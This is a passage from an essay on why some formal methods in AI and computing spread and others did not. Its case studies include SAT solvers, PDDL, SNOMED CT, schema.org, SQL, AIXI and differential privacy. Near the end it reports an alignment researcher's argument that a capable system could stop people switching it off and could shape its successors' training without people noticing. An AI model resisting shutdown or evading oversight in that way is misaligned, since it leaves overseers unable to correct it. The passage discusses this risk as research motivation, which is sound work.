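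The most serious objection is that the money may have followed the results. DARPA changed its policy after expert systems had disappointed people, and the rule-based program lost the first contest, before scores could have reshaped the field. BBN already had its statistical program, so at least one company preferred the method before there was a prize for it. Benchmarks also predate DARPA's contests. According to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, they first appeared in the late 1950s and faded in the 1970s, so a shared test was evidently not enough to make machine learning dominant while data and computing power were scarce. Some of the researchers in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* place the rise of benchmarks in language research in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods were already displacing rules. They describe benchmarks as a way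 to keep track of a field that had grown too large for everyone to know one another.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are very good at, and the networks are so opaque that it is hard to judge them any other way. If that is right, the question of which came first may have no single answer for the years after 2012, but it still makes sense for the 1980s, when rules and statistics were both serious options.

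Contests reached speech research about a decade before they became common in language research, so someone could compare the two areas by counting papers on rule-based and logical methods in each from about 1975. If such work declined in each area only after contests arrived, the contests probably caused much of the decline. If it declined at about the same time in both, cheaper computing and larger datasets would be a better explanation. Company records would help too, because engineers who had to ship a product had reason to choose whatever worked, even without a contest. If most of them had abandoned rules before 1987, academics mainly learned from DARPA's contests what engineers in industry already knew.

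Until someone collects that evidence, the record supports a fairly modest version of the sociological explanation. Unconditional funding let logicists continue for a long time without users, and public scores made it much harder to ignore methods that worked better on the chosen tasks. It is much less clear that logicism would have spread under different incentives, since the rule-based program in 1987 had a fair chance to win but lost.

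## The view that logical AI succeeded in parts and lost its name

Logic-based AI may have a better record than its critics admit. In Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Ramanathan Guha said that techniques rooted in Cyc had touched most people's lives. Guha worked on Cyc in its early years and later became a research vice-president at Google. A broader version of his claim is that engineers adopted the useful parts of logical AI, renamed them and stopped thinking of them as AI. If so, searching for logical AI under its old name will miss most of its influence.

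Four cases are documented well enough to test this view: solvers that check chips and software, languages for describing planning problems, the logic behind medical terminologies, and the vocabulary publishers use to label facts on web pages.

### Solvers for chips and software

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true, or to show that none exist. The formulas contain only variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". They can express a general rule like McCarthy's, that a person can walk between any two things in a walkable place, only by listing every case. In 1960 Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam needed a method for SAT as one step in a procedure for proving theorems. Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published a more practical method in 1962, and most solvers still build on it.

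Chip designers can use such a method to check that two circuits always agree. Suppose an engineer replaces a circuit that outputs ¬(a ∧ b) with one that outputs ¬a ∨ ¬b. The solver searches for inputs on which they differ. If the first output is true and the second is false, then a and b must both be true, but that would make the first output false, a contradiction. The opposite case fails in the same way, so the circuits are equivalent. The engineer could have tried all four combinations of inputs here, but a circuit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations.

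On larger formulas, the solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s, researchers added clause learning, in which the solver identifies the guesses that caused a contradiction and adds a clause to the formula that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. *Satisfiability Checking and Symbolic Computation* (2016) credits this step to Marques-Silva and Sakallah and reports that solvers can handle inputs with millions of variables. Some much smaller inputs are still very hard. According to *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026), circuits that multiply numbers are among the most difficult to check.

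Faster computers explain only part of the improvement. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old and new solvers on the same 200 formulas, with 15 minutes for each. On a 2019 computer, the best of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 solved 93. On a 1999 computer, the best of three solvers from 2016 to 2019 solved 106. The new solvers on the 2019 computer solved between 188 and 195. Better algorithms therefore contributed at least as much as better hardware, though the formulas had to be small enough for the old machine, so the experiment is weak evidence about the largest problems. Sutton would probably count SAT solving as search, one of the two methods he favours, but much of the gain came from people's ideas about how to search.

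Industry adopted SAT soon after these advances. Claessen, Sheeran and colleagues describe it as largely a theoretical subject before about 1999, and say that engineers who checked circuits at that time mostly used binary decision diagrams instead. SAT solvers later became a vital component of commercial tools for checking hardware. Not all formal checking of chips depended on SAT, though. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine* describes how Intel's engineers stopped running their usual coverage-driven tests on the core execution unit of one processor and relied mainly on formal verification, using symbolic simulation.

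Researchers then extended SAT to formulas about integers, text strings and other kinds of data, an extension called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) describes how Microsoft used an SMT solver, Z3, to find security bugs. In one example, a program crashes when x + 3 equals 13. A test with a random 32-bit number has about one chance in four billion of triggering the crash. Microsoft's tool, SAGE, runs the program with x = 0 and records that it continued normally because x + 3 was not 13. It then reverses that condition and gives it to Z3, which returns x = 10.

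During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft's testers fed programs large numbers of altered files to make them crash. SAGE found about a third of the bugs discovered this way, even though testers usually ran it last, after the other tools. Microsoft's product groups did not have to use SAGE, so SAGE's developers had to win them over by finding bugs that other tools had missed. The groups' use of it is strong evidence of a change in practice, since the people paying for the tests could have used the computing time for something else.

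Amazon uses SMT solvers on an even larger scale. Customers of its cloud service write policies that determine who can access their data, and they can easily make data public by mistake. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) describes Zelkova, a program that translates a policy and a question about it, such as whether it grants public access, into a formula for several solvers. Customers would have trouble formulating the right question, so Amazon's services formulate it for them and show them only the answer.

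Speed matters because if the solvers run out of time, Amazon's storage service treats the data as public and locks it down, which can shut out legitimate users who have changed nothing. When a new version of one solver was slower on many easy questions, Amazon's engineers kept the old version running beside it. Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, also says that Amazon uses solvers more than a billion times a day, including checks of code and hardware.

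Researchers still hold annual competitions for these programs. The winner of the main SAT track in 2026 solved 276 inputs, with up to 5,000 seconds for each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a competing team. It is easy to confirm that a solution is correct, but harder to confirm that none exists. The rules in SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) therefore require main-track solvers to output a proof whenever they answer that there is no solution. A separate, formally verified program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the solver itself.

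### From STRIPS to PDDL

Nils Nilsson, who later defended logicism against McDermott and Birnbaum, published the planner STRIPS with Richard Fikes in 1971. They presented it as "a new approach to the application of theorem proving to problem solving". STRIPS keeps a list of the facts that are true in the current situation. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add.

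For example, driving a truck from Paris to London requires that the truck be in Paris and that a road connect the two cities. The action deletes the fact that the truck is in Paris and adds that it is in London. The package remains in the truck because the action doesn't delete that fact. This "sleeping dog" strategy let Fikes and Nilsson do without frame axioms. They still used a theorem prover to determine what was true within a single situation, but used ordinary search to choose actions. Many later planners needed no theorem prover at all.

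STRIPS therefore derives directly from the situation calculus, with most of the logic removed. Classical planners of this kind also assume that nothing happens except through the planner's own actions, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that the planner can observe everything (*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, 2026). McCarthy would have found these assumptions too narrow for common sense.

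In 1998 McDermott, who had left the logicist camp eleven years earlier, and several colleagues designed the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, so that planners could compete on the same problems. One PDDL file describes the available actions, and another the starting situation and the goal. In the manual, *PDDL*, Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) hoped that the language would encourage researchers to measure performance and share sets of problems.

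The full PDDL language was much richer than STRIPS, but its users mostly ignored the extra features. All five planners in the first competition solved STRIPS problems with slight extensions. McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, reported that an attempt to include other forms of planning had failed for technical and organizational reasons. ICAPS's *PDDL papers* records that the organizers of the 2000 competition left out features nobody had used in 1998, including domain axioms, hierarchical actions and safety constraints. Later versions added features, but according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide to the language, most planners support only STRIPS or a small extension of it.

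Competition on this smaller language did produce better planners. In *Planner Museum* (2026), Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues ran 29 planners from past competitions on the same problems and modern computers. The best of the 1998 planners they could obtain solved 42 problems, the best from 2000 solved 537, and the best from 2023 solved 953. Some old planners still beat newer ones on particular kinds of problem, but since 2008 each competition has produced a planner that solved more problems overall than any earlier one.

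General-purpose language models can now do the same job as planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models and planners 360 newly generated PDDL problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best planner. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, the model still solved 231. The planners needed far less computing power, since they ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. A small program called VAL checked every plan the models produced, which it could do only because the problems were in PDDL. PDDL and VAL may therefore stay useful even where people no longer need the planners.

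Most of this evidence comes from planning researchers. It shows that PDDL became the standard language of a research community, which is a much smaller success than Microsoft's and Amazon's use of SMT solvers.

### Description logics and medical terms

A semantic network is a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, such as "colour" from "elephant" to "grey". It was a popular way to represent knowledge in the 1970s, but the links were ambiguous. The "colour" link could mean that every elephant is grey, that a typical elephant is grey, or only that some are. Description logics grew out of attempts to give such diagrams an exact meaning. Each is a restricted part of standard logic, and its designers choose the restrictions with a reasoning program in mind.

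Designers of description logics restrict what users can write so that the logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always correctly determine whether a sentence follows from a set of others. Standard first-order logic, with its general statements about "all" and "some", is undecidable because no such program exists for it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted a description logic as the basis of its Web Ontology Language, OWL. Reasoning in the main version is decidable but can take impractically long, so a later revision included a smaller version, OWL 2 EL, in which the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Profile Specification* uses a subset of that smaller version for SNOMED CT, a large terminology for medical records. Simplified definitions in this style look like this:

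| Statement | Reading |
|---|---|
| ViralPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃causedBy.Virus | Viral pneumonia is, by definition, pneumonia caused by some virus |
| InfluenzaPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃causedBy.InfluenzaVirus | Influenza pneumonia is, by definition, pneumonia caused by some influenza virus |
| InfluenzaVirus ⊑ Virus | Every influenza virus is a virus |

Nobody has entered a link between the two diseases, but a program called a reasoner can derive one. Any case of influenza pneumonia is a pneumonia caused by some influenza virus. Every influenza virus is a virus, so the case is also a pneumonia caused by some virus, which is the definition of viral pneumonia. The reasoner therefore adds:

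InfluenzaPneumonia ⊑ ViralPneumonia

A hospital that searches its records for viral pneumonia can then find the patients whose doctors recorded influenza pneumonia.

SNOMED CT leaves out "not", "or" and "only", so it can't define a pneumonia that wasn't caused by bacteria, or one caused by either a virus or a fungus. SNOMED International acknowledges that the people who write its definitions would like some of these features, but it leaves them out mainly so that reasoners can finish in a reasonable time. In *Does SNOMED CT post-coordination scale?*, the fastest reasoner organized the whole terminology plus a million added expressions in 42 seconds. People have tried to get around the restriction by sending only the difficult parts to a more powerful reasoner, but SNOMED International reports that this has not performed as well as hoped.

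SNOMED International's *A development path towards an OWL-based SNOMED CT* explains that the terminology's meaning came from description logic, but its notation imitated frames, the records with named slots that Cyc's developers also started with. SNOMED CT is now in routine use. BioPortal's *SNOMED CT, US Edition* describes it as the core general terminology for electronic health records, and the National Library of Medicine (2026) lists a new international edition dated 30 October 2026. SNOMED International runs a reasoner before it publishes each edition, so hospitals can use the finished hierarchy without running one themselves, and doctors who choose a code from a menu don't need to know that logic was involved.

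### The Semantic Web and schema.org

Guha co-led Cyc before he turned to the web. In 1997 he and Tim Bray described the Meta Content Framework, which applied ideas from frames and semantic networks to web pages. Each site would publish some facts, and together these would form one large graph of things and their relations. An early diagram combined information about the singer Tori Amos from several sites.

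In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and his colleagues described a much more ambitious version, the Semantic Web. Pages would carry data with exact meanings, and software would reason over data from anywhere on the web. Between 1997 and 2004 the W3C developed standards for this, including OWL and RDF, a format for simple statements. After 2006 many supporters concentrated on linked data, a more practical programme that gives every person, place and object its own web address so that different sites can refer to the same thing.

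Guha, Brickley and Macbeth report in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* that libraries, governments and the life sciences published much good linked data, but that few sites adopted it outside fields with professional information managers. A site may have facts about tens of thousands of things, and agreeing with every other site on an address for each one is too much work. The paper gives no count of sites that use linked data, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

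Google, Microsoft and Yahoo started schema.org in 2011 with a much smaller aim. Schema.org is a vocabulary of types, such as "event" and "recipe", and relations, such as "start date", that publishers add to their pages. Google and Yahoo had already found that sites would label their data if the labels improved how their pages appeared in search results, but each search engine recommended different labels. With schema.org, publishers had to label their data only once for all three search engines.

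| Year | Size of the vocabulary | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 297 types, 187 relations | Launch |
| 2013 | | 5 million sites and 15% of crawled pages |
| 2015 | 638 types, 965 relations | At least 12 million sites and 31.3% of a sample of 10 billion pages |
| 2024 | More than 800 types | More than 45 million web domains |

The 2013 figures come from a talk by Guha that Bergman (2013) reported, and the most recent ones from Dublin Core's *Schema.org*. The counting methods differed, and a domain is not quite the same as a site, but these differences are too small to explain the growth.

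The designers of schema.org deliberately put most of the work on the few companies that read the data and very little on the millions of sites that publish it. They did not require shared addresses for things, and they expected the search companies to clean up errors. They also avoided theory where they could. Booksellers and printer manufacturers both need to distinguish a design from a single copy of it. The designers were tempted to look for a "grand theory of mass produced items and their common properties", but they described books and other products in different ways instead. They wrote that the hierarchy of types was mainly there to help people browse, and contrasted it with Cyc's attempt to represent common sense.

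Google uses these labels as one source for its Knowledge Graph, a store of linked facts about well-known people, places and things that it introduced in 2012. Gmail also reads them, so when a restaurant emails a labelled booking confirmation, Google can remind the customer when to leave, based on location and traffic. McCarthy's problem of planning a trip to the airport was similar, but the reminder needs only a few labelled facts and ordinary code.

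### Whether the parts count as a success

None of this is what McCarthy set out to build. A critic can fairly object that the defenders missed their goal and then redefined it to fit what they had achieved. The objection is correct about logicism's own aim because, as with Prolog, nobody is using these tools as steps toward a general database of common sense.

Their success is still relevant to whether research on logic changed practice. But the defence needs limits, because if every program that contains an "if" statement counts as a success for logic, no outcome could count as a failure. Two reasonable conditions are that the tool came from people or ideas in logical AI, and that it still relies partly on logical inference.

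| Tool | Came from logical AI? | Does inference still do the work? | Use outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT and SMT solvers | Only partly | Yes | Routine in chip design and at Microsoft and Amazon |
| STRIPS and PDDL | Yes | Mostly search over lists of facts | Limited evidence |
| Description logics in SNOMED CT | Yes | Yes, before publication | Routine in health records |
| schema.org | Yes, through Guha | Very little | Very wide |

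Description logic meets both conditions best. SAT solving has the strongest record in industry but the weakest connection to logicism. Davis and Putnam were working on theorem proving, but McCarthy thought the Advice Taker differed from earlier theorem provers mainly because he wanted to state the know-how for finding a proof in the formal language itself. In a SAT solver, that know-how is in ordinary code. The advances of the 1990s also owed a lot to people who wanted to check circuits, and engineers would quite possibly have had much the same solvers if nobody had proposed the Advice Taker. Schema.org clearly descends from logicism, but its designers succeeded largely by leaving out the reasoning.

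Logical AI also lost its name. Amazon's customers see an answer about their data and doctors see a list of diagnoses, so a survey of people who use AI would miss both. This explains why the influence of logic looks smaller than it is, but not why so few people used the situation calculus, circumscription or Cyc's full knowledge base, which all kept their names. Their limited use still has to be explained by the theory, the incentives, or both.

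Partial success was also worth more to logical AI than it might be to a framework for safety. A program that checks circuits is useful even if nobody ever formalizes common sense. A proof that one component of an AI system works correctly may also be useful on its own, but the system can still cause harm through a component nobody has proved anything about.

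## Which features went with influence

Each of the three explanations fits part of the history of logical AI, so that history alone isn't enough to show which is right. Comparing formalisms from several fields is a better test, especially where one spread and a closely related one did not.

### Relational databases

In the 1960s, getting an answer from a company's data often required a specialist to write a program. According to IBM's *The relational database*, the computers cost hundreds of dollars per minute to run. In 1970, Edgar Codd of IBM proposed a remedy in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. He defined a relation on sets S₁, …, Sₙ as a set of rows, each taking its first value from S₁, its second from S₂, and so on. A table is a convenient way to draw a relation.

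His example was a company that records its parts, its projects, and how many of each part it has committed to each project. Database systems of the time arranged such records in trees or networks, and he drew five arrangements, including one that listed projects under the parts they used and one that listed parts under their projects. A program written for one arrangement to find a project's parts would fail on at least three of the other four, so reorganizing the data meant rewriting the programs.

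With relations, the company keeps one table of parts, one of projects and one of commitments. In SQL, the query language that grew out of Codd's proposal, the request looks like this:

```
SELECT part.number, part.name, commitment.quantity
FROM part, project, commitment
WHERE project.name = 'alpha'
  AND commitment.project = project.number
  AND commitment.part = part.number
```

The query describes the rows the user wants, and the software works out how to find them. The company can change how it stores the tables without breaking the query. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce published the first version of the language at IBM in 1974. According to a review of Chamberlin's *50 years of queries* (2024), the relational model probably did more than any other innovation to bring computers to ordinary business users.

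Codd used predicate calculus, the same logic McCarthy used, and noted that the main earlier use of relations for data was in deductive question-answering systems. Green's QA3, from the year before, was one such system. It accepted general rules as well as particular facts, so it could search forever without finding an answer. Codd explicitly set logical inference aside. A relational database holds only particular facts in finite tables, so software can always answer a basic query by checking rows.

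Like Hayes, Codd published his theory before the software, and his paper doesn't discuss how to build a system. But a payroll office could use a single table without waiting for anyone to finish the rest. Users didn't have to accept the theory either. Codd required every row in a relation to be distinct, but SQL allows duplicates, and the difference has never mattered to most programmers who use it.

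### Bayesian networks

Logicists handled uncertainty with default rules and exceptions. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, used probability instead, and his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* became the standard account. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The variables with arrows into xᵢ are its parents, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product:

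P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Bayesian networks made probability practical for larger problems. A full probability table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, but a Bayesian network needs at most 240 numbers if no variable has more than three parents.

Suppose a house alarm goes off whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake, and each independently has a 1% chance of happening on a given day. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises from 1% to about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that probability falls back to 1%, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. This is nonmonotonic reasoning, and it doesn't require a hand-written rule about how earthquakes affect beliefs about burglars.

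Default logic often gives little guidance when evidence conflicts, as in the Nixon example. A network gives a probability, which people can check against how often such cases turn out each way. Rough inputs also cause only limited errors. If the true burglary rate is 2%, the 50% in the alarm example should have been 67%. That is a real error, but far less serious than the effect of a contradiction in classical logic, which makes every statement provable.

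In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation with Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and the time it takes can grow exponentially in densely connected networks. People therefore used approximations or kept their networks sparse. Microsoft put Bayesian networks into printer troubleshooters in the 1990s. The hidden Markov model, which won the 1987 speech contest, is a simple special case of a Bayesian network that predates Pearl's theory. Neural networks have since replaced both kinds of model in much of speech and vision.

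### Markov decision processes and AIXI

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, mostly uses a formalism that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. The best achievable value of a state satisfies

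V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, if γ is 0.9, an action that earns 1 now and leads for certain to a state worth 10 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

A program can learn without being told the probabilities. It acts, observes the reward and state that follow, and moves its estimate a little toward what it observed. Researchers could therefore start with one game or one controller and see whether the score went up. But the household robot with 200 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. For problems this large, researchers usually train a neural network to estimate values, which gives up most of the mathematical guarantees but has worked very well in games such as Go.

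A Markov decision process also requires someone to decide what the states are. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed around 2000, removes that requirement. The agent considers every program q that could be generating what it observes and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. It discards programs that disagree with its observations so far, and then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the weights that remain:

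a* = argmaxₐ Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward if q is the environment and the agent does a, then acts optimally)

This is slightly simplified, because the optimal later actions depend on what the agent goes on to observe. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described the work as the first mathematical theory of general AI. Hutter's slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, present it as a unified view combining decision theory with a theory of learning.

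No computer can run AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the stronger result that no procedure can even produce a series of guesses sure to settle on AIXI's choices. They also found a version that comes within any chosen margin ε of optimal and for which such a procedure exists. But such a procedure may give no sign of when it has settled, so the result gives engineers little direct help.

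In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built a program that replaces AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors and looks ahead by sampling possible futures. It learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man from scratch, and the team called the results encouraging. David Silver, a member of the team, later led the work on AlphaGo, a Go program that also searched by sampling but used neural networks in place of AIXI's weighted programs. AIXI may have influenced what some researchers thought was possible, but that is difficult to measure. The lecture notes *AIXI and universal intelligence* describe it as a useful ideal that mainstream practice has moved away from.

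### Differential privacy

Statistical agencies want to publish facts about groups without revealing facts about any one person. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues gave this aim an exact definition in 2006. Let M be a program that adds random noise to its answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible outputs,

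P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

Suppose a health agency publishes how many people in a town have a disease. One person's record can change the count by at most 1, and Dwork and colleagues proved that adding noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to limit how much that record affects the published result. If ε is 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, and one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The average error is 10 in both a town of 500 and a city of five million, but nobody would notice it in the city.

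The definition allows people to learn general facts. If the data show that smoking is associated with heart disease, anyone can infer something about a known smoker, but they could have inferred it without that person's record. The guarantee also holds whatever else an attacker knows. Older methods lack this property. If an agency withholds certain numbers from a table, an attacker who learns one of them elsewhere may be able to work out many of the others.

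The US Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, in an online map of where people live and work. Google, Apple, Uber and Microsoft followed. For the 2020 census, which determines seats in the House of Representatives and the allocation of at least $675 billion a year, the Bureau used it to replace a method that swapped records between households. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Bureau had to keep the details of swapping secret, but could publish the new program's code and settings without weakening the protection. At a National Academies workshop, Philip Leclerc said another reason was that proofs offer some protection against future attackers with more data and better computers.

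The Bureau had to adapt the theory considerably. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the Bureau had to protect many overlapping areas and groups without knowing how people would later use the data, and it had to publish numbers that looked plausible. The program added noise to counts at each level of geography, then adjusted the results into a consistent file with one record per person. It added no noise to some totals, including the national population.

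The guarantee was also weaker in practice than the 2006 example suggests. Under a standard conversion, the setting for the data used to draw electoral districts corresponds to an ε of about 18, with a one-in-ten-billion allowance for the bound to fail. Since e¹⁸ is roughly 66 million, that bound alone guarantees very little in the worst case. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and failure allowance gives a very incomplete picture of the protection, because other pairs also hold. Still, a deployed system can have a valid proof of a guarantee that few people would find reassuring.

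*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (4 June 2026), a Department of Commerce order, banned added noise from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must instead make data coarser, for example by rounding or grouping, and may withhold data only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. The ban also covers record swapping, so the Census Bureau can't return to that earlier method. It doesn't affect the 2020 data already published.

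Many data users think the ban will leave them worse off. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from APDU, an association of public data users, argues that noise is often more accurate than rounding and that small places will lose most. Kansas, for example, has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people. Experts in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) had the same worry about neighbourhoods and rural areas. The American Community Survey's first release under the new policy appeared on 29 October, according to Census State Data Centers (2026), after a delay that APDU had called indefinite. The Bureau expects to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029.

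Other organizations still use differential privacy. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) catalogued 21 deployments, and Harvard researchers have since opened a public registry. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* gives everyday examples such as Apple's counts of popular emojis and Google's reports of how busy a restaurant is. Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* has a separate group for organizations that mention differential privacy without publishing their settings, which leaves outsiders unable to tell how much protection their systems give.

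### Six features in fourteen cases

Six features might explain why some of these formalisms spread:

1. Parts: a part is useful before the whole is finished.
2. Test: people outside the community can check whether it worked.
3. Data: data or machines supply most of the content, so people don't have to write it by hand.
4. Errors: it still works reasonably well when some inputs are wrong or missing.
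5. Cost: the computation grows slowly with the size of the problem.
6. Tool: outsiders can use a tool without accepting the theory.

The first seven rows are formalisms that became routine somewhere outside research, and the last seven are those that had few outside users or fell well short of their aims.

| Case | Parts | Test | Data | Errors | Cost | Tool | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
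| Relational model, SQL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Standard |
| Bayesian networks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Standard, now less central |
| Markov decision processes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Standard |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Standard in places |
| SAT and SMT solvers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Standard |
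| Description logics | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Absorbed |
| schema.org | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standard |
| Prolog | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Some applications |
| PDDL | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly own community |
| Cyc | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some customers |
| Fifth Generation machines | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Own community |
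| AIXI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Own community |
| Situation calculus, circumscription | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Own community |
| Naive Physics | No | No | No | No | Untested | No | Mostly cited |

The two groups differ most in whether part of a formalism was useful without the rest. This was true of all seven formalisms that spread and only two of the others. The relational model is the clearest example, since even one table can be worth the effort of making it, while Hayes's axioms were of no use until most of them existed. Prolog is an exception, because even a small program could be useful but the language never became a common choice for general programming.

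An outside test helped Markov decision processes spread, because anyone can see whether a program's game score improves. PDDL's competitions were also an outside test, but they did little to spread it beyond planning researchers. Companies adopted differential privacy without such a test, since nobody can observe that a person's secret stayed safe. They did so largely because of a proof and because researchers had shown how to attack the alternatives.

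A system whose content is written by hand can still be widely used. Specialists write the definitions in SNOMED CT by hand, and hospitals use it every day. Cyc is the obvious warning against this approach, especially when compared with programs that learn from play. But learning does not guarantee practical use either, since AIXI would learn everything from experience and is still impractical.

The comparison with default logic suggests that Bayesian networks gained a lot from tolerating rough inputs. SAT solvers spread without that tolerance. One wrong clause can make the answer wrong, but engineers accept this because software generates the clauses directly from a circuit or program.

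Description logics are the best example of influence going with easy computation, which SNOMED CT's designers put ahead of expressiveness. Bayesian networks spread even though exact calculation can be intractable, so it seems to be enough that the cases people care about can be computed in practice, possibly with approximations. AIXI does not meet even this weaker condition.

SQL shows that a formalism can become widely used once outsiders have a tool that hides the theory. Having a product does not guarantee wide influence, however. Cyc had a product and paying customers but did not change how most people built software.

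These comparisons have serious limits. Fourteen cases are few for six features, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out. Some cells are debatable. For example, one could mark SQL "yes" on errors because a wrong record usually spoils only the answers that use it. A few changes like that would alter the ranking of every feature except the first. The selection also favours famous successes and well-funded disappointments over forgotten formalisms.

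The features are also correlated. A formalism for a bounded problem is usually easier to test, needs less compute and has parts that are more useful on their own, so narrow scope might explain several of them. It can't be the whole explanation, because PDDL is narrow too.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanation that logic was the wrong theory of thinking holds only in a narrower form. In its broad form, it predicts that formalisms relying on deduction would do badly and formalisms for learning under uncertainty would do well, regardless of who funded them. Bayesian networks and Markov decision processes fit this prediction. But SQL answers queries by logic, SAT solvers and description logics perform deductions, and all three spread, while AIXI is about learning and did not. The deductive tools succeeded on subjects where people could agree on exact definitions, such as circuits,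 company records and disease names. None succeeded at the open-ended everyday reasoning that McDermott was writing about.

The sociological explanation predicts that formalisms with similar mathematics will fare differently if outsiders can judge and use only one of them. Codd's tables and QA3 fit this prediction, but Codd's version was also much easier to compute with, so incentives may have had little to do with the difference in influence. The 2026 census order is cleaner evidence that institutions matter, because officials stopped the Census Bureau from adding noise to new statistics that June even though the theorems behind differential privacy had not changed. PDDL counts against the stronger claim that a public score is enough to spread a method. In the table, tests and tools separate the two groups about as well as learning from data does, so the counts give no reason to prefer this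 explanation to the first.

According to the third explanation, useful parts of a framework spread even when the framework fails, and people then forget where the parts came from. Description logics and schema.org support the first claim, since both descend from more ambitious work on logical AI. But some ambitious frameworks, such as circumscription and AIXI, have contributed little that engineers use. The second claim has less support outside logical AI. SQL, Bayesian networks, Markov decision processes and differential privacy all kept their names after they became useful, so a change of name is probably not the main reason a framework seems to have few users.

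## The case for a theory of alignment before building, and its record

Developers of modern AI have mostly worked by trial and error. Researchers in alignment theory expect this to stop working once AI systems are more capable than the people building them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. While a model is below human level, people can usually judge its work and correct its mistakes. Above that level, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, so people may not notice when the training goes wrong. And if the first serious failure involves a system that can stop people from switching it off, people may not get a second attempt.

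The theorists conclude that designers need to understand in advance what it means for a system to have a goal or to accept correction. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, contrasts AI with other engineering, where people can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen yet. A bridge engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold before any lorry crosses it. Nobody can yet calculate how a trained network will behave when it has much more power than it had in testing.

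McCarthy and Hayes defended logicism because they thought theory would make intelligent machines possible, so the success of neural networks counted against their case. The case for alignment theory differs because alignment theorists expect others to build such machines without a theory, and they fear the result.

### Agent foundations and two related programmes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on this the longest. According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong about this, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

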